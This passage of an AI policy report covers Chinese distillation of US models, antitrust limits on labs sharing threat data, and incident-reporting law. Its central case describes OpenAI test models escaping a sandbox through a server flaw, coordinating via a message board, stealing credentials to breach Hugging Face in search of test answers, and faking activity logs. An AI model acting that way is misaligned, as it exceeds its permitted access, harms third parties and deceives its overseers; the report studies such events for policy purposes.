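The advisory does not generally credit particular labs, but some of its details match what labs had already published. According to SecureWorld, it describes MiniMax switching to a new Claude model within 24 hours and cites industry disclosures of networks that managed tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic had reported both in February. The agencies may have had other evidence, but the advisory does not necessarily confirm Anthropic's account independently.

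Other facts probably came from elsewhere. The agencies say StepFun distilled several Claude models, although Anthropic named StepFun in neither of its disclosures. They also list models from Google and xAI, whose use Anthropic could not have observed. They say Moonshot also distilled GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can download. OpenAI would normally have no record of such use, so the information may have come from a hosting company or intelligence.

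The two September documents are hard to reconcile on Moonshot's use of Claude Fable 5. The agencies write that Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic writes that only one distillation case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. It describes attempts on Fable in its account of Zhipu, which eventually gave up. It says that most of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to the weaker Opus models. Anthropic may have left something out, or the government may have information that Anthropic lacks.

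The advisory's dates also conflict. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, and that it released R1 in early 2025. But the American models they list include GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but the stated period would still be too early. OpenAI or Anthropic could have spotted this quickly, so agencies that use labs' information should let the labs check the draft before publication.

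The agencies are more cautious about the Chinese government's role. They write only that it "likely" knew of the campaigns, and they do not claim that it directed them.

### What competitors may tell each other

Antitrust law limits the sharing that the agencies call for, because it forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. American courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by examining whether the agreement harms competition more than it promotes it.

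The law concerns agreements between companies, so it hardly restricts a single lab that tells the FBI what it has seen. It matters to governments mainly because each lab sees only part of a campaign. If the labs cannot share their findings with each other, an agency gets several incomplete reports and has to combine them itself.

Most of the information labs need to exchange about distillation is easy to defend. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) cites a list proposed by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. The list includes account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts, which are prompts turned into codes that another lab can match but not read. A competitor could not learn a lab's prices, computing costs or next release date from any of these.

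According to Anthropic's September report, Zhipu tried to acquire hacking skills from another American lab's best model before releasing GLM 5.3. Zhipu used Claude to grade that model's answers, which is presumably how Anthropic noticed. Anthropic could safely tell the other lab who was behind the campaign and what they wanted, provided each lab then decided for itself how to respond.

The risk grows when the labs agree on a response. If both promised not to sell to a reseller, a court might consider this an illegal boycott, even if the reseller served distillers. If they agreed to charge heavy users more to make distillation more expensive, they would be fixing prices.

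Acting together against distillation is also more delicate than acting against ordinary hacking because the suspects are competitors. When American labs work together against DeepSeek, they may protect their models from fraud, but they may also keep prices higher for customers who would have chosen DeepSeek. This gives their lawyers reason for caution, although simply exchanging indicators would probably hold up in court.

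### Why companies still hesitate

According to Just Security, companies' lawyers often cannot approve contact with a competitor quickly, because the legal analysis depends on the details of each case. The federal government, states and private parties can all sue, and a private plaintiff who wins can collect three times its damages. Even the perception that enforcers might act can deter a cautious company, as Lawfare argues.

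Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, testified that its members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. Because of antitrust concerns, they had not discussed how to counter it. This fits the reports from April, which described information sharing to detect distillation but no joint response.

The companies have asked for guidance for years, but in late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which dated from 2000. CEI, a free-market research group, complained that the agencies had offered no replacement. The agencies have since asked for comments on new guidelines, and CEI and several other organisations urged them to cover AI safety and security. In April 2026, the Trump administration promised to help companies coordinate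 against distillation, but by August neither agency had issued guidance on AI security.

The agencies have solved a similar problem. In 2014, they found that antitrust advice was making companies reluctant to share information about cyberattacks, and declared that antitrust was not "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". Congress wrote an antitrust exemption into the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act the following year. The exemption would probably help with some distillation cases, such as those involving stolen API keys. But the Act is a poor fit for cases where a distiller pays with a real card and breaks only the terms of service.

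Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it would challenge a planned collaboration. ProMarket warns that an alliance of AI companies for cyber defence could become a front for a cartel, and recommends these letters as a safeguard. They often take months, which is too slow to respond to a campaign that changes target within a day. But a lab could ask once for approval of a standard form for exchanging indicators and then use it in every case.

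Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the existing routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than the public debate implies. He is probably right about plain threat information. The three labs' exchange through the Forum suggests that their lawyers accept some sharing of it.

### The bill and its second purpose

On 23 July 2026, senators from both parties introduced a bill to remove the doubt. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would let companies exchange information in good faith about certain serious AI risks without violating antitrust law. These risks include distillation that significantly threatens national security, if the distiller is linked to China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. The information-sharing provision would not permit boycotts, price fixing or the exchange of price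 and cost data. Companies that relied on the exemption would have to prove their good faith, and companies that received information would need internal controls to limit its use for other purposes.

These limits are sensible, especially the one on countries, which prevents American labs from using the exemption against an American start-up that sells a cheaper model. But the bill changes only antitrust law, so it would not settle whether the Stored Communications Act allows a lab to send a customer's prompts to another company.

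The bill's second purpose is much more controversial. It would let companies agree to delay or limit the development and release of AI models if they notified the Justice Department first. Just Security's article supports this, and its authors disclose that they advised the bill's sponsors. They argue that if only one of several labs with similar new models restricts access, distillers can use another lab's model. But an agreement to hold back products resembles the output limits that cartels set to raise prices.

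Most of the recent opposition concerns such delays. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and permission to agree on limits to AI development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration dismissed a request for an exemption to coordinate a slowdown as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. In November, when asked about slower releases, most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) rejected a formal exemption but welcomed guidance.

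Congress should therefore put the two measures in separate bills. An exemption for exchanging indicators would change competition law only slightly and has a precedent from 2015, but it may fail if it stays in the same bill as permission to delay new models.

### Do the labs just want protection from competitors?

Labs gain when the government acts against distillation. Chinese companies offer cheaper alternatives to the labs' models, often with downloadable weights, and sanctions could make those alternatives harder to sell. In its February post, Anthropic also argued that distillation strengthened the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it already supported.

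One comparison suggests that these interests matter. Anthropic's September report describes a Chinese app studio that also reached Claude through resellers. In two weeks of April 2026, the studio ran more than 4,700 fake dating personas that talked to at least 25,000 people, mainly targeting Americans. Anthropic told Apple, Google and other AI labs about the scheme, but its account mentions no government, and no public advisory seems to have followed. The dating apps deceived thousands of people, while distillation threatened American companies and the country's lead over China. The agencies stress that lead, as well as the time and money that distillation saves Chinese developers.

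However, distillation is also much easier to disclose than most other misuse. A lab can prove its case with counts and account data, without publishing anybody's conversations. The accused can be a large company, which can defend itself, whereas a report on biology might ruin an individual scientist. Publishing the figures does not help anyone make a weapon. Several labs can also recognise the same campaign. So even a lab with no commercial interest would probably say more about distillation than about a virologist whose activity looked suspicious.

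Distillation also poses a security risk. Anthropic says that its safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model, and that in its own research such a model could gain dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the collected exchanges contained little about those subjects. If a company then publishes the weights, nobody can monitor how people use them. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but outsiders can test it when the weights are public. A government institute could download the model and measure how much it helps with hacking or dangerous biology, and whether it refuses such requests.

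It is much less clear how far distillation explains China's progress. Meserole testified that distillation had helped narrow the American lead from 12 to 18 months to four to six months. But Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models might not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

The Chinese government rejects the accusation. After the advisory, Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web. An article from Fudan University argues that the dispute lets Washington extend its domestic policy agenda into diplomacy.

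Distillation is a legitimate and useful technique, as the American agencies acknowledge. A company can do it without stolen credit cards and false identities, either with the model owner's permission or by using a model whose licence allows it. The charge of fraud is therefore separate from whether distillation is legitimate. It is also separate from the American labs' own legal disputes, though these make them awkward accusers. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* notes that artists, authors and publishers are suing the labs, alleging that they trained models on their work illegally.

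Commercial interest therefore explains part of the attention distillation gets, but it does not make the evidence false. A government should take a lab's report of fraudulent accounts seriously and examine its policy demands separately. The evidence that Alibaba ran thousands of fake accounts supports closing them, but it has little bearing on how many chips the United States should let China buy.

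### Secrets that reached Anthropic by accident

Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their customers' questions to Anthropic, though the customers believed they were writing to a Chinese model. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Xiaomi also sent Claude its users' saved conversations to turn them into training data.

Some of this material was extremely sensitive. An IT operator who worked with data from a Russian defence agency exposed live credentials for a government database. Engineers working on a Chinese police system were building a tool to compare people's movements with police records using national ID numbers. Another user, who Anthropic thinks is probably linked to the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. The conversations also contained a Chinese technology company's plans for a flagship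 AI programme, and the names and contact details of hundreds of Xiaomi's users.

Anthropic obtained these secrets without breaking into anything, but it is partly unclear what it may do with them. It clearly may not log in to the Russian database, because American law prohibits unauthorised access to computers even with a working password. It is harder to say whether Anthropic may give the conversations to an agency, since the Stored Communications Act may or may not cover chatbots, and these users had neither chosen Anthropic nor agreed to its terms. Anthropic does not say whether it gave the material to any government or warned the owners.

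The case for sharing is strongest for the Russian credentials. An intelligence agency might learn something from the database that helps Ukraine, and few Americans would object. Anthropic argues in its chapter on biology that secrets researchers disclose by accident can have defensive value.

But a lab that routinely passed on such secrets would be collecting foreign intelligence. Foreign companies, including those in allied countries, would have to assume that anything they typed into an American model might reach the NSA. Foreign governments could respond by banning the models, and would have good reason to. The lab would also be choosing which countries to help spy on, a decision that belongs to elected governments.

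A better rule would be for the lab to tell the responsible agency, in general terms, that such material exists, and to hand over the contents only under a legal order. If the material revealed an imminent attack, the lab could use the emergency exception. It should hide live passwords from its own staff as soon as it recognises them, and warn their owner if that is safe. If the owner is an ordinary company, the warning would be a short private message. A lab need not help the Russian military secure its database, although Anthropic's public report may have done so.

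The surveillance cases need a different response. Anthropic could not safely warn the person in Chengdu, and the local police might be the ones watching them. Anthropic did publish a description of the system, without names, which at least shows human rights groups and other governments how such surveillance works.

Xiaomi's users had done nothing wrong, and no government needs their details. Anthropic could notify the services through which many of them had reached Xiaomi's models, so that those services could warn their customers. Anthropic should delete the personal data once it is no longer needed for the investigation. This conflicts to some extent with the labs' wish to keep conversations longer to detect misuse, which would leave them holding more of other people's secrets.

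A lab should close such accounts unless an agency formally asks it to wait, gives a reason and sets an end date. As with the weapons projects, the lab might want to leave the accounts open to learn from them, but here the delay would also expose more people who do not know where their words are going.

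## Incident reports required by law: the Hugging Face breach as a test

Anthropic chose to publish its figures on distillation, and OpenAI chose which threats of violence to report to the police. But the law now requires labs to report a few serious events. They have had to notify California of these since January 2026, the European Union has a similar rule, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027.

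The first prominent test of these rules came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models itself, so no user had misused them. But the same definition of a reportable incident determines whether a lab must report what its users do, and California officials concluded that it did not cover even this break-in.

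### How OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which models attack pieces of software and try to retrieve a hidden code from each. The company had switched off the filters that its public products use to block dangerous hacking. It had also confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where they could install software only through an internal server. OpenAI (2026) explained that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that server, used it to reach the internet, and guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers to the test.

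Copies of the models worked together by leaving each other messages on the internal server, which they used as a message board. About 1,200 copies found the board, and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. On 10 July one copy collected Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed online. Two days later the models had administrator access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers.

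Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent and mentioned a report to law enforcement, but the company did not yet know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. Its staff linked the alert to the breach the next day, and the company told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates and attributes most of the break-in to an unreleased research model and a smaller part to the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

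### The definition of a critical safety incident

California's law, SB 53, requires labs to report a "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists four kinds:

- Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- Harm results "from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
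- A developer loses control of a frontier model, "causing death or bodily injury".
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. It must do so outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" to carry out a cyberattack or a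 crime such as murder or theft.

The rule on weights is narrow. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a lab's best model, the lab would not have to tell California unless somebody got hurt as a result. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a wider definition that also counts property damage from stolen weights, but that definition does not apply to incident reports.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident identically. Only California's law was in force in July.

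### Did OpenAI have to tell California?

Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI doubt that the law required a report of the breach. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm of a kind the breach did not cause, so only the fourth, deception, could apply.

The models may have deceived OpenAI, since they tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may also have just used every available means to solve the task, and in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. The exception for tests probably does not apply, because OpenAI was running ExploitGym to measure hacking in a closed environment, not to see whether models would attack a real company. The hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries quite far from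 the mass harm the law describes.

Later evidence strengthens the case for reporting. In late August METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, found that the models had faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" and wrote that AI agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". It would be awkward for the company to also argue that the breach showed no material increase in risk. Still, a lawyer could reasonably reply that nothing in the breach pointed to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

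The state had already decided by then that the breach "did not meet the threshold", as Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the legislature had not intended AI companies to report every security breach to the state.

This sequence illustrates Arnold and Llerena's main complaint about the definition. To know whether it must report an incident, a lab has to decide whether the model deceived its developer and how much that matters, but both usually become clear only after an investigation.

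A report would also have given the state little information. SB 53 requires it to include only the date, the reasons why the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. Arnold and Llerena also want to know how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the models had, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had missed earlier warnings.

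OpenAI eventually answered many of these questions voluntarily. It went public two days after its own alert, sooner than any of the state laws would have required. But it set the terms of the outside investigation. METR and Redwood could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well the company had responded.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced his own investigation. He may not need the definition, because SB 53 also penalises a large lab that breaks its published safety framework.

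### Recipients, deadlines and penalties

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, calls New York's 72-hour reporting deadline a marked departure from California's 15 days. Labs will send their reports to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will administer the law, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* page on Kris Yotam's wiki is the source for the 24-hour limit for imminent danger. The information on fines comes from eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*, which described the law as the governor first signed it in December 2025.

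| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
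| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duty since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

In California, only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and only from labs with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $1 million fine is small for a company of that size, so the publicity of a lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, which could reveal incidents that a lab failed to report.

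California exempts the reports from its public-records law. Officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explains how labs can submit them confidentially. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same four items for a New York report, so New York's shorter deadline will not bring more detailed reports.

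The EU's definition of a serious incident has a much lower threshold. It includes a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious damage to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of the laws that protect fundamental rights. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other harm. The code counts cyberattacks and the copying of a model's weights as cybersecurity breaches, whether or not anyone gets hurt.

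The Hugging Face breach fits the EU's wording far better than California's. However, the EU duty applies to models on the EU market, and an unreleased model did most of the damage. OpenAI did not mention a report to the AI Office in its July and August posts.

European authorities have to keep such information confidential, but the Act lets them share it with countries that sign a confidentiality agreement. The US government could therefore learn about an incident at an American lab from European officials. Arnold and Llerena recommend this kind of sharing, and they criticise state laws that restrict officials from passing on what labs tell them about models they use internally.

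### Five kinds of misuse under California's definition

The table applies California's definition to five cases of observed misuse, as if each had involved a frontier model after the law took effect.

| Case | Why the lab would not have to report it | When it would |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked request for help with a chikungunya grant application | The filter worked and nobody suffered harm. The user hid things from the lab, but the model did not. | After a weapon built with the model's expert-level help had caused mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage |
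| Chinese campaign against Sanae Takaichi | Swaying opinion is not among the three kinds of conduct that can make a risk catastrophic. | Practically never |
| Alibaba's distillation of Claude | Alibaba collected the model's answers, not its weights, and the model did what its users asked. | Practically never |
| GTG-1002's break-ins with Claude Code | People chose the targets and checked the results, and no known damage approached $1 billion. | After agents without meaningful human oversight had caused harm on that scale |
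| The Tumbler Ridge shooter's account | A person committed the killings, not a model, and the eight deaths are far below the threshold. | Practically never for a shooting by a human |

A lab could therefore see all five and comply fully with SB 53 without reporting any of them to California. The duty to report begins only when an attack has succeeded on an enormous scale, and by then the state would know about it anyway. Yet the legislature did have misuse in mind, because the law's opening findings mention "malicious uses" and name AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks.

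Whether the lab's filters worked does not affect whether a case is reportable. Anthropic's filter stopped the chikungunya application but let the orthopoxvirus application through. Neither would be reportable, although the second shows much more about the limits of the safeguards.

Because of the words about human oversight, whether a lab must report a hack may depend on how closely the hackers supervised the AI. Suppose a criminal gang uses an AI agent to shut down a chain of hospitals and causes $2 billion in damage. The lab would have to report the attack if the agent acted alone, but could argue that it had no such duty if gang members supervised the agent closely, even though the victims and losses were the same.

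California's 24-hour rule is also limited to cases where "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk", so the event must first meet the law's definition of a critical safety incident. A lab that reads a credible plan to attack a school the next morning has no duty under SB 53 to report it to anyone.

Whether SB 53 requires a report also depends on the model's size, because the law merely encourages reports about models below its computing threshold. The bird flu researcher in Anthropic's report used only two of the company's weaker models, which may fall below it. Labs rarely publish how much computing power they used to train a model, so outsiders often cannot tell which models the law covers.

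Under the EU's code, a lab would probably have to report the agent-run break-ins within five days. It might also have to report a shooting in Europe if it had reason to believe that its chatbot had contributed to the deaths. It would still not have to report the blocked biology request, the distillation or most propaganda. Europe therefore learns about more of the harm than California does, but both mostly learn about it after it has happened.

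### What labs have filed so far

No lab appears to have said publicly that it has filed a critical safety incident report in California. The Office of Emergency Services must produce its first anonymised summary after 1 January 2027, and New York's new office will publish annual reports from 2028.

At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders cannot easily check, because they cannot tell a report that was never filed from one that the confidentiality rule bars the state from releasing. If the first summary contains no incidents, that could mean that none met the definition or that nobody reported those that did, so it would not establish that the year was safe.

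Labs have described several events that the law did not cover. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that, days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not made public.

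Even without an incident, large labs must send California a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summary could mention early signs of trouble, but the lab decides how thorough the assessment is.

### The case for reporting near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. OpenAI had several before July. On 12 May a model left the first note on the internal server asking other models for a missing file, and on 26 May a model got onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed both kinds of behaviour in late May. When the models' activity crashed the server on 4 July, the people who handled the outage did not know what the message board meant. They rebuilt the server and the tests resumed.

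If SB 53 had covered escapes from a sandbox, the 15-day reporting deadline would have fallen around mid-June, about a month before the models entered Hugging Face. Even if the state might have done nothing with a brief report, a legal deadline would have given someone at OpenAI a reason to ask how serious the problem was and to tell senior staff. The benefit depends on employees recognising what they have seen, and OpenAI admits that its procedures for passing on such warnings were weak.

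Near misses that users cause can be just as informative. In the chikungunya case, the scientists' platform sent refused questions to another company's model. If both companies had reported this, an official could have compared their accounts and found out whether the second model answered.

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report the events most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks. They suggest covering events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or that expose a failure of safety or security. They accept a wide definition because each report is so short, and would keep narrow definitions for more burdensome disclosures. They also want regulators to be able to adjust the scope, since an event that surprises everyone in 2026 may be routine two years later.

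Support for a stronger law has grown since the breach. SB 1047, the bill that preceded SB 53, would have required annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after OpenAI's leaders and others opposed it. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face breach. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Ziosi et al. (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that the state will need to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

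### Volume, legal risk and the incentive not to look

The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, opposes a broad reporting duty. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that too many reports would obscure the important ones, and that each company would interpret a vague definition differently. The Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a narrow rule, but the large number of unusable child-abuse reports in the United States supports their point. If companies had to report every blocked question about a pathogen, most of the reports California received would be about students and novelists.

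The Forum would leave near misses to voluntary exchanges. It fears that companies will tell each other less if what they say there can trigger a legal duty. Voluntary reporting sometimes works. On 3 August Britain's AI Security Institute told OpenAI about 19 events in which models had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. But the institute was reporting on other organisations' models, and a lab has much more reason to stay silent about its own failures.

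Part of that reason is legal. SB 53 keeps reports from the public but gives labs no protection from lawsuits, and the attorney general, who can sue for penalties, may also handle the reports. A frank description of a failure could become evidence against the company that wrote it. American aviation reduces this problem by having pilots send near-miss reports to NASA instead of the regulator. A prompt report can also spare them a penalty for an unintentional violation. California could bar officials from using a timely near-miss report to fine the lab that sent it, unless the lab had acted recklessly or lied.

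A wider duty could also encourage labs to monitor their models less. The deadline in SB 53 starts when a developer discovers an incident, so a company with poor monitoring has less to report. OpenAI had software that reads its models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on the tests that led to the breach. The company says the current version of the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. Under a broad reporting rule, a lab that ran such software everywhere would file more reports than a careless competitor and might look more dangerous.

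The same applies to users' conversations. A lab that sells zero data retention to more customers will discover less misuse and have less to report, without breaking any rule. Arnold and Llerena see a similar problem with risk assessments, which companies would be tempted to skip or do badly if only a completed assessment created a duty to report. They recommend setting minimum requirements for the assessments and letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, so that the most diligent lab does not suffer for what it finds.

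California should therefore widen the definition, but only to a few events that a lab can recognise without a long investigation: an outsider copies a model's weights, a model enters another organisation's systems without permission, or a user obtains substantial help towards a weapon that could kill many people. The lab would send a short notice whether or not anyone had been hurt, and add the details later. For blocked attempts, a quarterly count and a description of new methods would be enough. The state would also have to set a minimum standard for monitoring and have auditors check that labs meet it. Otherwise, the new duty would fall mainly on the labs that already monitor most closely.

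Such a law should not cover propaganda or threats of violence. The police or a social media platform could do most of what a state emergency office can do about either, and do it sooner.

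## Proposals for a permanent channel between companies and governments

No law requires AI companies to report most of the misuse they observe, so governments usually learn of it only if a company decides to tell them. Since 2023, companies have made several public promises about sharing information, and officials and researchers have proposed standing bodies to receive it. The promises cover very little information about users. Existing bodies mostly handle software flaws and attacks on AI models, so a company that suspects a virologist of misusing its model still has no obvious place to report it.

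### What companies have promised

In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House. Nine more companies joined later. The companies promised to work towards sharing information with governments and each other about trust and safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. Almost any misuse could count as a trust and safety risk, but the companies did not say which cases they would share, how quickly, or with which agency. They also promised to create or join a forum for these exchanges, and four of the original seven announced the Frontier Model Forum five days after making the commitments.

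Labs then published safety frameworks, which describe how they test models for catastrophic risks and what they will do if they find any. In the 2025 versions, Anthropic promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection. Google DeepMind said it aimed to inform authorities if a model reached a dangerous level of ability and posed a serious risk that the company had not reduced. Both commitments concern what a model can do, so a lab could meet them without telling anyone what its users had done.

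Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), which dates from 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: safeguards on the models, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor, and a board committee that oversees the rest. None of the four involves telling the government about users, and neither do the deadlines that followed in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five, including one for hiring the auditor by 31 December.

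Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security that November. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. A serious incident could include misuse, so this promise probably comes closest to covering what companies observe. The US government, Google and Meta did not sign.

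### How outsiders scored the promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the 2023 commitments, counting only what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights.

This method works well for commitments that a company can fulfil in public, but poorly for information sharing. A lab that quietly briefs the FBI every week would get no credit, while one that announces it has joined a forum could get some without sharing anything.

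*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They measure the quality of written plans, not whether a company has warned anyone.

The Future of Life Institute has a panel of experts grade companies in several areas, including information sharing. The information-sharing grade covers notifying governments of serious incidents, but also practices such as publishing the instructions that shape a model's behaviour. A company can therefore score well in this area by being open about its products. No company got an overall grade above C+ in the institute's December 2025 index.

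The auditors whom the accord requires will work inside the companies, so they could take 50 serious cases from the past year and check whom the company told, how long it took, and whether the decision followed the company's own criteria. The company could then publish the totals without exposing any user. The accord does not ask for this, but a board committee could.

### The protocol the White House is writing

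The administration is separately planning a reporting system. Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted a charter on 15 October 2026 and has 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. The period ends in mid-February 2027.

Emil Michael, a senior Defense Department official, leads the task force's committee on reporting and response. According to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026), his job includes developing ways for labs to give the government "early warnings and systemized notifications" of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) and other issues.

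It is unclear how much observed misuse this will include. People jailbreak chatbots every day, many of them for fun, so a system that took in every case would be useless. "Other issues" could mean almost anything. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's first case involved an Anthropic model that had submitted visa applications during a test, not misuse by a user.

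The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". But the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, so labs do not know what penalty they face for reporting late or what protection they have if they report promptly. The protocol should at least specify which events labs should report and who will read the reports.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

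Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The six participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In its May 2026 brief, the Forum lists three kinds of information that they share: flaws in models, including jailbreaks; threats from people who try to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them; and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking.

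The chikungunya platform would fit this proposal because its operators disguised their requests and evaded a ban. So would the prompts hackers used to convince Claude that they were testing a client's defences. The Tumbler Ridge account and the campaign against Sanae Takaichi fit poorly, since neither involved an attack on a model or a dangerous new ability.

Members may use what they receive for nine purposes, all related to safety or security. For example, Google could use a warning from OpenAI to improve a filter or design a test, but not to win OpenAI's customers. The nine purposes do not include informing the police, so a lab that learns from another about a user planning an attack would probably have to ask the lab that shared the information to report the user.

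The Forum says that the exchange has led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at its members, but its brief gives no examples or figures. It is still exploring how to share information with governments. Members would probably admit fewer weaknesses to each other if an official were listening, but governments cannot rely on the exchange to learn about misuse until it shares information with them.

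### The AI information sharing and analysis center

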